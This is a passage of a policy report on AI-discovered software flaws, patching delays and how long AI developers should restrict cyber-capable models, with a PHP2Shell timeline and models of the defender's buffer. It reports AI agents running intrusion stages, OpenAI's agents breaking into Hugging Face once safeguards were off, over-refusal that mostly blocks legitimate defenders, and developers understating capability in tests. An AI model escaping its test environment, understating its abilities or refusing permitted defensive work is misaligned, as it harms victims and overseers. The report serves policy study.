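So far attackers have exploited almost none of the new vulnerabilities. About 200 of the roughly 95,000 published by early November, or 0.2%, were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. CyberScoop reported a higher share for 2025, 422 of more than 40,000, or 1%. But that figure comes from VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, so the apparent fivefold fall may partly reflect differences in what the two lists include.

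If attackers had again used 422 flaws while the number published rose to 100,000, the share exploited would still have dropped from 1% to 0.4%. The number of exploited flaws is therefore more informative than the share, and it seems to have stayed level. Business Standard found no rise in CISA's catalogue by July. VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), showed no growth either.

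One reason may be that software makers found many of the flaws themselves. Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in the July Chrome update. In the model of two competing searches, the defender found these flaws first. Many users got the fix through an automatic update, but an attacker could still study the update and attack people who had not installed it.

However, the exploited share for 2026 will almost certainly rise. About half of the year's flaws had been public for less than four months when Hackaday gave its figures, and attackers often take longer than that to start using a flaw. Investigators also need time to discover attacks. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese spies used an unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter software from at least early September, more than two months before the vendor released a fix. Those attacks could not be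 counted until somebody discovered them.

Attackers have meanwhile begun to use AI to work faster. In November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant reported that some attackers let AI agents run whole stages of an intrusion. At least one group no longer needed a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Two decades earlier, Arora and colleagues had inferred from their honeypots that attackers learn from patches, but a person still had to study the patch and write the exploit. If a program can do this cheaply, an attacker can run it on each of the thousand fixes in a monthly update.

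Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Business Standard that the average time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 in 2026. This is one company's estimate and, like the Zero Day Clock, depends heavily on which flaws and dates are counted. It also can't show how much of the change is due to AI.

Uptake time is especially hard to measure here. The phf script and Metasploit's modules had release dates, after which anyone could use them. Attackers could not simply download Mythos Preview in April, and the Google report does not establish which model the attackers used. Seven months passed between Anthropic's announcement and that report, but this interval does not measure how fast attackers adopted a public tool or how long Anthropic's restrictions held them back.

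OpenAI disclosed that, in an accident in July, its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, within hours. Business Standard reports an estimate that a person would have needed weeks. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for a test that was supposed to stay inside an isolated system. The incident gives some idea of what such models can do, but not of how many criminals have comparable ones.

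### PHP2Shell, hour by hour

AI models helped find PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws that led to the rush of PHP updates in October. Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell* (2026) credits researchers from OpenAI and the security companies Calif and Wiz. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) identifies OpenAI's model as GPT-5.6 Sol. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, but they had not considered it urgent and disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions.

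The models therefore seem to have helped most with the next step, proving that the flaws could be exploited. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), wrote that this took a chain of steps close to the limit of what people could manage, and that AI models had made it much easier. The models thus did much of the work that a fuzzer leaves to the attacker.

Tom's Hardware dates the discovery to the week of 19 October, but it was probably earlier. By that week the researchers and maintainers had already agreed to publish on 22 October, and Linux distributors received the patches in advance. The table gives the events that followed, with times from Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) and Pentest-Tools.com.

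| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time from patch |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's honeypots record an attempted attack | About 4 days before |
| 20 October | Details leak on the website Hacker News | About 1 day before |
| 21 October, about 08:30 | The security company ELLIO sees the first scans | 5.5 hours before |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the patches, a day early | 0 |
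| 22 October | Cloudflare has counted millions of attempts | About 1 day after |
| 23 October | 34.4 million installations are still vulnerable | About 2 days after |

Reports gave different dates for the first attack because they counted different things. Measured from the patch, time-to-exploit was negative: the first attempt came about 4 days before the patch in Amazon's data and 5.5 hours before it in ELLIO's. Others reported 19 minutes, measured from the disclosure. All of these figures are for attempts, and Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* found no confirmed success after millions of attempts. Measured to the first confirmed break-in, time-to-exploit was therefore positive and at least a day or two.

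Reports also disagree about whether the leaked code worked. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* describes it as a working exploit and cites a security company that had confirmed several incidents of exploitation. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the samples published before the patch did not work. Root.cz's account fits better with the long absence of confirmed break-ins, and security companies often call an attempt "exploitation" whether or not it succeeds. A researcher's honeypot later recorded the first confirmed success, on a server one version behind the patched release.

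Nobody has publicly explained the attempt on 17 October. Someone who knew about the flaws in advance may have tested an exploit or passed it on, or an attacker may have found them independently. Independent discovery has become more plausible because different people can now point similar models at the same code. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have several times seen a researcher find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They decided to release fixes more often instead of collecting them for a larger update.

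Defenders had a patch for Heartbleed almost a day before the first attacks in 2014, but in 2026 they received the patch after the first attempted attacks. Installation followed the earlier pattern more closely, and many owners of old versions again had no finished update. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

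The repair was also incomplete in the same way as the 1997 mail-server fix. Root.cz reports another flaw, then unpatched, that could let outsiders run code on some PHP servers. PHP's developers advised owners to switch off the feature involved until a patch was available.

### Do the older cases still help?

Earlier tools, including Miller's first fuzzer, also found bugs faster than developers fixed them. Anthropic's open-source scans have not yet led to fixes at a faster rate than fuzzing has. OSS-Fuzz helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities between December 2016 and May 2025, or about 130 a month. Anthropic's 629 patches come to about 90 a month if all of them date from after the April launch, and fewer if some are older.

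Companies that repair their own code have done far better than open-source projects. Microsoft fixed more than 5,100 vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, over four times its total for all of 2025. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. It attributes the difference to these companies changing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic sells this product and no outsider has checked its figure, but the contrast fits what happened at Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

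The older scanners, fuzzers and exploit frameworks did not write patches, but AI models can. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to include a candidate patch with a report whenever Anthropic's tools produce one. A maintainer still has to check that the patch works and breaks nothing else. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This moves the testing from Canonical to its customers. A company with good automatic tests may be protected days sooner, while one without them takes on a risk it can't easily judge.

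Some practices have changed unusually fast. Oracle announced monthly releases within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and CISA shortened its deadlines for the most dangerous flaws two months after it. By comparison, compulsory scanning took nearly ten years to follow SATAN. But Oracle and CISA changed rules they already controlled, and organizations still have to act on the new rules.

It is too early to judge changes to defaults and product design. Seven months after SMBRelay came out, Microsoft's first patch for it was still seven years away. It is also too early to know whether AI tools will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as Anthropic argues fuzzers did, because nobody knows how many flaws are left.

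Repeated discoveries of the same flaw could help to estimate that number. If two independent searches find a and b flaws in a program, and m of these are the same, the total is roughly

N ≈ ab / m

If one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 20 in common, the program has about 400 flaws, of which the two teams have found 160. If they had 70 in common, the total would be about 114, and only about four would remain to be found. Two teams using similar models will tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Anthropic's 1,654 duplicates can't be used for this estimate because they come from one searcher finding the same flaw more than once. The 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are more useful, but that number also depends on how long Anthropic took to send its reports.

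## What do release policies assume about the time defenders need?

AI developers must decide who may use a new model long before anyone can tell how many software flaws are left to find. They rely partly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's policy requires extra safeguards or limits on release. A threshold could also depend on how well prepared defenders are, such as how quickly they install patches. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking depend almost entirely on what the model can do.

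### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the conditions for developing and releasing the company's most capable models. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if, equipped with tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

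OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text it will halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. In a later post about cyber resilience, OpenAI described High models as able to write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which brings the two levels closer together. They still differ mainly in how many systems the model can break into and how much help it needs.

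Neither definition includes a length of time for defenders to adapt or a measure of their readiness. Once a model has crossed a threshold, an internal committee weighs its ability, the harm it could do, the safeguards, and whether other developers have already released comparable models. The definitions account for defenders only by requiring that the targets be "hardened". If power companies protected their systems better, the same model would find fewer ways in and might no longer count as Critical.

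OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework only if the harm would be immediate or could not be remedied. In effect, OpenAI assumes that defenders will have little chance to react once a severe attack has started, so protections must be in place beforehand.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The rule makes some sense, because restricting a model does less good once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. But it means OpenAI could loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor's release while defenders were still patching.

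### How OpenAI released Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, its first (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

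In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The company was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, said that both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent.

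OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber features to only a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the testers as a handful of partners. OpenAI warned that the safeguards in the general version might flag legitimate work.

Such mistakes can be common even if the safeguards are accurate, because most people who ask about vulnerabilities are not criminals. Take a hypothetical million security requests, of which one in a thousand is malicious. If the safeguards stop 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones, they block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests are legitimate. A policy aimed at attackers can therefore mostly inconvenience defenders who are not among the chosen testers.

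OpenAI also has commercial reasons to widen access. Fortune reports that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rated Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses). All approved Daybreak Red customers were to get it over the following weeks. When OpenAI approves customers, it judges whether they can be trusted. It could be right about all of them while most machines still lacked patches for the flaws the model had found.

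OpenAI said the model had helped write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches. Organisations in the Cyentia Institute's data patched Linux very slowly, so a few weeks would be too short for most of them unless they patched these flaws much faster.

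OpenAI has delayed other releases for longer. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. Defenders also benefit from such a delay, but its length depends on how soon OpenAI can show that the model is safe to release.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models against theft and building in safeguards against misuse.

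Toner objects that this gets harder every year. Training the most capable model becomes more expensive over time, but matching what an older model could do becomes much cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government might be able to supervise the few companies that build the largest models, but to keep a particular hacking ability from criminals for good, it would eventually have to supervise owners of ordinary computers.

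She therefore wants to use the delay to prepare. The buffer begins when it is clear what attackers will soon be able to do, and policymakers can lengthen it by supporting limited delays before a capability spreads or by forecasting the capability earlier. If criminals will get a capability in October, a convincing forecast in January gives defenders three more months than a demonstration in April.

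Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. The operators of power grids and water systems might also need longer than the buffer to change their practices.

Bernardi and colleagues describe more fully what defenders could do in the meantime. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm once an AI capability has spread, from measures that change which capabilities exist or who has them. Adaptation can make an attack harder to attempt or more likely to be punished, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on infrastructure, they suggest international agreements on prosecuting attackers, AI tools that find and patch flaws, and backup power for hospitals. They advise governments and companies to repeatedly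 identify risks, choose and carry out responses, and check whether those responses worked.

Patches, safer defaults and regular scans are meant to stop attacks from succeeding. Unlike patches, measures that limit the damage don't require anyone to know the flaw in advance. A hospital that has practised restoring its computers from backups could recover faster from another attack like WannaCry, whichever vulnerability it used. Records of patching speed therefore leave out part of what defenders can do with a buffer.

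Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages to give society more time to adapt, but they don't say how much. They point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Who gets access first?

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that a delay is worth little unless defenders get the tools and help they need during it. In a May 2025 report, they and their co-authors introduced the term "differential access" for giving defenders more use of a model's hacking abilities than attackers get, and offered developers three approaches.

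A developer that promotes access makes a model widely available and encourages defenders to use it. This suits models with modest abilities, especially if attackers can already get something similar. A developer that manages access gives different users different versions. For example, makers of operating systems might get the full model. Vetted researchers might get a version that can prove a flaw is exploitable but won't plan an attack on a named target, and everyone else would get a version with the usual safeguards. Under the most restrictive approach, deny by default, only a few defenders may use the model, or at the extreme, only its developer and governments. The developer could still test others' systems for them.

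The choice depends on the model's ability, how well a defender could use and secure the model, and how many others depend on that defender. The 2025 report thus considers defenders' readiness, but mostly their readiness to handle the model. It criticises developers for often basing access decisions on how a capability could be misused, without asking whether important defenders could safely adopt it, and cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example.

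The report does suggest in one passage that a developer could admit more defenders as existing vulnerabilities are fixed and security improves. This comes close to a release rule based on adaptation, but the report gives no figure for how many vulnerabilities have to be fixed.

Project Glasswing closely resembles one of the report's proposals, in which developers and a small group of software and security companies use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used products. OpenAI mixed the approaches with Astra, releasing the model broadly but reserving its strongest cyber features for a few partners.

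### How long does the buffer last?

Restrictions on a closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, become much less useful once an open-weight model is equally good at hacking. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI, by contrast, can withdraw a customer's access to Astra.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

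AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks that called for a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a code. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from February. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. A complete attack on one network required 32 steps across about 20 machines and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as a model from November 2025.

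The headline range understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro was behind the leading models. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it came out. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the leaders on that test. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to a real attack than the short tasks.

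Other estimates are similar, although not all of them concern hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* based its estimate on outside data about AI models in general. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an estimate that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a month before AISI published its test results.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Open models behind by |
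|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attacks | More than 7 months |
| Strait, June 2026 | Leading models | Perhaps 5 to 7 months |
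| AISI's trends report | AI models in general | 4 to 8 months |
| Ee and Kraprayoon | AI models in general | About 8 months |

All these figures describe how long open models took to catch up in the past. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI warns that its results can't predict how soon open models will match them. A later test by AISI and its US counterpart suggests that matching them won't be easy. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open model better at hacking than GLM-5.2, trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser. But a difference in scores can't be converted into months until an open model reaches the same score.

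The gap could also be shorter than AISI measured, because AISI did not tune the open models for best performance and so probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, but this made the test easier for both open and closed models and may not have changed the gap much.

Attackers who switch to an open model may also get more attempts for the same money. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, about 45 times as much as the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $0.28.

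Some attackers may not have to wait for an open model. A foreign government might develop an equally capable model, steal one, or train one on a restricted model's outputs. For defenders facing such an attacker, the buffer may be shorter than any figure in the table.

### Is restricting access worth it?

OpenAI, Toner, and Ee and Kraprayoon all think defenders can use a head start. OpenAI's October 2026 post, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window" before advanced hacking ability becomes widely available. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gains time to produce and distribute a vaccine. China kept the virus out for about two years but did not vaccinate enough of its elderly people, and many died when the restrictions ended.

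Glasswing's early results support this warning. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. The same head start helped companies like Microsoft far more, because they had the staff to repair their own products.

Smaller defenders have the most reason to object to restricted access. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support it, concede that it divides organisations into "AI haves and have-nots" and makes a developer's claims about its model hard to check. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large US firms. Hospitals, ports and water companies in other countries also depend on software, and attackers will target them whether or not they have access. Dan Farmer rejected this kind of restriction when he refused to limit SATAN to a select group.

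Small organisations arguably gain more from safer products than from using the model directly. When Google repairs Chrome, a clinic gets the fix without having to understand the flaw. A hospital using the model would need staff to supervise it and make sure its repairs didn't interrupt treatment. This argument is strong for browsers and operating systems, which reach millions of users. It is much weaker for a water company's own software or a badly configured server, because no supplier will search those for mistakes. Small organisations also have to install the fixes they receive, and many do so late.

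Ee and Kraprayoon therefore recommend that governments pay for tools that such organisations can use and send engineers to help install them. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. They would start with essential services such as water and electricity, and with software that many sectors share. In their view, neither Anthropic's access for a small group nor OpenAI's wider, tiered access includes a concrete plan for supporting the organisations that need help most.

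The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping models from spreading can gain a few months at most, so governments should focus on resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want security experts to use AI to test schools, hospitals and small businesses, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. These measures help against attackers whatever model they use, while a restriction can fail all at once if somebody finds a cheaper way to train a capable model.

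Like Anthropic, Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent, noting that these tools far exceeded what people could find unaided and were still free to everyone. The precedent is less reassuring than the two suggest, because defenders took years to make fuzzing routine, and attackers using fuzzers still had to write the exploit themselves, which the newest models can do for them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that AI might again give attackers a temporary advantage.

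A supporter of staged access could reply that a few months are valuable in just such a period. A company can postpone a release immediately, while a school may need years to replace its old computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They think restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They mainly object to government control over which models companies may publish. They fear that officials would have to keep extending that control to more models and researchers, because every new open model would weaken it.

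Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Toner rejects permanent restrictions and supports short delays. In practice, they disagree mostly about what governments will do with the extra months. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires many public bodies to work together and that the US government has a poor record of this. If it does no better this time, schools and hospitals will be about as exposed at the end of a delay as at the beginning, except where suppliers have fixed their software.

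## How could historical times be used to set a threshold?

A delay of a few months helps only if defenders can finish important work in that time. The history of older hacking tools gives rough figures for how long different kinds of defensive work take. When setting a release policy, a developer could compare those figures with the delay it can offer. The method below for making that comparison is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested it.

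### Five steps

1. Name the harm that the policy should prevent. "Cyberattacks" is too broad. "Criminals use the model to break into hospitals through flaws in software that suppliers still maintain" is specific enough.
2. Choose the kind of adaptation that would prevent this harm. Here it is installing patches. If the danger were a technique such as relaying log-ins, a software maker would have to change a default.
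3. Find out how long this adaptation took in similar cases, and use a slow percentile of those times, such as the 90th, instead of the median.
4. Estimate when attackers will be able to get a model that is good enough to cause the same harm. The time until then is the buffer.
5. Compare the two times. If even slow defenders finish within the buffer, early access can prevent most of the harm. If they don't, they have to start earlier, work faster or use another form of protection.

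The third step matters because attackers can search for the slowest defenders. Suppose that ten groups of hospitals need 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 90, 150, 300 and 900 days to patch nearly all their machines. A buffer of 120 days is more than twice the median of 55 days, but three of the ten groups would still be exposed when it ended. A policy that aimed to protect nine groups would need 300 days. The choice of percentile depends on the harm. Society can tolerate some defaced websites, but a policy meant to protect power grids should cover nearly all of them.

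### How much patching fits into four or seven months?

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models need four to seven months to catch up. A buffer of that length would last about 120 to 210 days. The half-life formula then gives the share of machines still exposed when the buffer ends. The table uses half-lives from the Cyentia Institute and Empirical Security.

| Half-life | Exposed after 120 days | Exposed after 210 days | Days until 10% are exposed |
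|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days (Google and Microsoft products) | 2% | 0.1% | 73 |
| 100 days (nearly 300 organisations) | 44% | 23% | 332 |
| 159 days (more than 500 organisations) | 59% | 40% | 528 |
| 900 days (Linux and SAP software, a minimum) | 91% | 85% | 2,990 |

For products with a 22-day half-life, a four-month wait is enough for most purposes. For those with a 900-day half-life, even seven months achieves little, and extending the wait from four months to seven protects only another 6% of machines. A developer that releases a model to everyone at once can't choose a separate date for each product, so it has to wait for the slowest product that matters or accept that some owners will be exposed.

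The figures for long waits are also too optimistic, because real patching slows down more than the formula allows. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) points out that companies often install patches on scheduled dates, so an average repair time is a poor guide to how fast fixes reach particular machines. Splitting the machines into groups doesn't solve this, because each group still waits for its own date.

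The patching half-life applies only once a patch exists. If a maintainer takes 90 days to write one, only 30 days of a 120-day buffer remain for installing it. Even with a 22-day half-life, 39% of machines would still be exposed at the end of the buffer, compared with 2% if the patch had been ready on the first day. Finding the flaw takes additional time.

### When reports arrive faster than fixes

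If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, the number of open flaws may matter more than the half-life. With O₀ flaws open at the start, r new reports a month and f fixes a month, the number open after m months is

O = O₀ + (r − f) × m

If maintainers start with no backlog, receive 1,000 reports a month and fix 400, they will have 2,400 open flaws after four months of early access and 4,200 after seven. A longer delay makes the backlog larger for as long as reports outnumber fixes. If the searching stopped after four months, maintainers would need another six to clear the backlog.

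These figures are invented, but Anthropic's open-source scans show the same pattern. Between 22 May and 2 November, the company reported about 650 flaws a month and learned of about 100 patches a month. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports were mistaken and some patches went unannounced. It still grew, unless Anthropic missed most of the patches.

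A large backlog is less dangerous if maintainers can tell which reports are serious. If only 100 of the 1,000 monthly reports are serious and maintainers can recognise them, a capacity of 400 fixes a month is enough to fix them all. Sorting the reports may therefore help as much as writing patches. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to check AI-assisted findings, rank them and pass them to the right defenders. The announcement gave no figures on how much sooner anyone repaired a flaw.

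### The buffer is uncertain too

Treating the buffer as exactly 120 or 210 days hides the risk that attackers get an equivalent model early, for example by stealing it. Commey treats both sides' times as random. Let μ be the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which capable attackers obtain a substitute for the restricted model, and τ the length of the early-access period in years. The chance that defenders finish before attackers have a substitute and before the public release is

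μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, so most defenders get no protection from it. Even an unlimited head start would barely help, because the chance of success can never exceed one in nine.

Uncertainty about when attackers will get a substitute also hurts quick defenders. Suppose that attackers need 165 days on average to get one, the middle of the 120-to-210-day range, and that the number of exposed machines halves every 22 days. If attackers always needed exactly 165 days, 0.6% of machines would still be exposed when they got their substitute. In Commey's model, with no public release in the meantime, an average of 16% would still be exposed. The model assumes that attackers are as likely to succeed in the first week as in any later week,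 which gives them about a one-in-six chance of having a substitute within a month. That is probably too pessimistic if the substitute is an open model that somebody still has to train, but it may be reasonable if attackers steal a model.

### A published estimate of 168 days

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates a best length for early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It models a race between a defender and an attacker in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model that side is using.

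With Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Dividing one by each chance gives the average number of weeks per step. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready after about seven weeks and the defender ships a patch after about ten. An attacker with only the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 needs about twelve weeks, so the defender finishes first. Giving both sides the better model therefore doesn't help the defender, who has more steps to complete.

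In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best early-access period was 24 weeks for two flaws and 12 weeks for one. The answer also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer. They could not find public data on this, so they tried a range of costs and picked one within it. They say their model supports giving defenders access first but does not establish a precise duration.

The installation stage is the weakest part of the 168-day figure. Landolt and colleagues took an average repair time of 63 days from an industry report and assumed that coverage rises in a straight line until every machine has the patch on day 63. Under that assumption, the average repair time would be about 32 days, not 63. An exponential curve with a true average of 63 days would still leave 37% of machines unpatched on day 63. The model therefore leaves out owners who take longer than 63 days, for whom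 a long buffer matters most.

The success rates are also estimates, which Landolt and colleagues got by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts. They gave it benchmark results and data from the Zero Day Clock, whose early figures are unreliable. When they varied the rates within the range over which the simulated experts disagreed, giving defenders access first was still the best choice in 95% of trials for Mythos Preview. This is better evidence that defenders should go first than it is for how long their head start should be. The result also assumes that attackers stay a full generation behind until the public release, which Commey does not assume.

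### An earlier trigger, a fixed date or measured readiness

If slow defenders need longer than the buffer, a threshold could trigger earlier. With a half-life of 100 days, the share still exposed takes 332 days to fall to 10%. If the buffer is 120 to 210 days, defenders would have to start four to seven months before a model with the dangerous ability exists. A developer could give them that time by setting the threshold at a lower level of ability or by acting on a forecast.

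Historical times can't be used to set a threshold for every kind of adaptation. The median wait for a safer default was about eleven years, and nobody can reliably forecast a model's hacking ability that far ahead. For hacking techniques that depend on old designs, product makers would have to begin changing defaults whether or not a particular model is near a threshold. In the meantime, organisations could isolate vulnerable machines or practise recovering from attacks.

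An early trigger also causes false alarms. If developers keep restricting models that turn out to be harmless, customers and governments may stop taking the warnings seriously. The trigger may also give no advance warning, because a new model may pass both the early and the dangerous level at once. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could make its model appear weaker than it is by testing it with poor tools or too little computing time.

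A fixed release date is easier to check. There is no standard length for the delay before release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but someone leaked them after 12 days. A leak like this would end the buffer long before the planned date.

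A deadline gives defenders a reason to hurry. Landolt and colleagues build on Arora, Telang and Xu's older model of how long to keep a vulnerability secret. In that model, the best deadline is long enough for the software maker to write a patch but short enough to push the maker to start. But a fixed date arrives even if defenders have done nothing. A developer can also make the period look longer by counting from its first announcement, even though most defenders got access weeks later.

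Commey recommends tying an early-access period to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of important open-source software and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the fixes. For example, a developer might continue early access until 90% of the hospitals' machines had the relevant patches. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a similar approach for society as a whole, using observable indicators to measure how well communities can absorb a shock and plan for later ones.

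Readiness is closer to the policy's goal but harder to measure. During the PHP2Shell repairs, more than half of the PHP services on the internet did not report their version. Whoever chooses which machines to count can also change the result, such as by leaving out old hospital equipment that no longer gets patches. If the rule is based on the number of open flaws, a developer can meet it by searching less or by closing reports as duplicates. An outside body would have to choose the sample and keep searching for new flaws.

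Some participants would benefit if the target were never met. Companies with early access keep an advantage over their rivals while the restriction lasts, and Commey points out that a developer can earn subscription revenue from controlled access whether or not it makes anyone safer. A software maker that repairs its products slowly puts its own customers at risk under a fixed date, but under a readiness rule with no deadline it can also delay everyone else's access.

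Delaying a model's release can also hurt defenders who are denied access to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own computers. The commercial models were already on sale, so the case doesn't show what a delayed release would have done, but it does show that a rule aimed at attackers can slow down a victim during an emergency.

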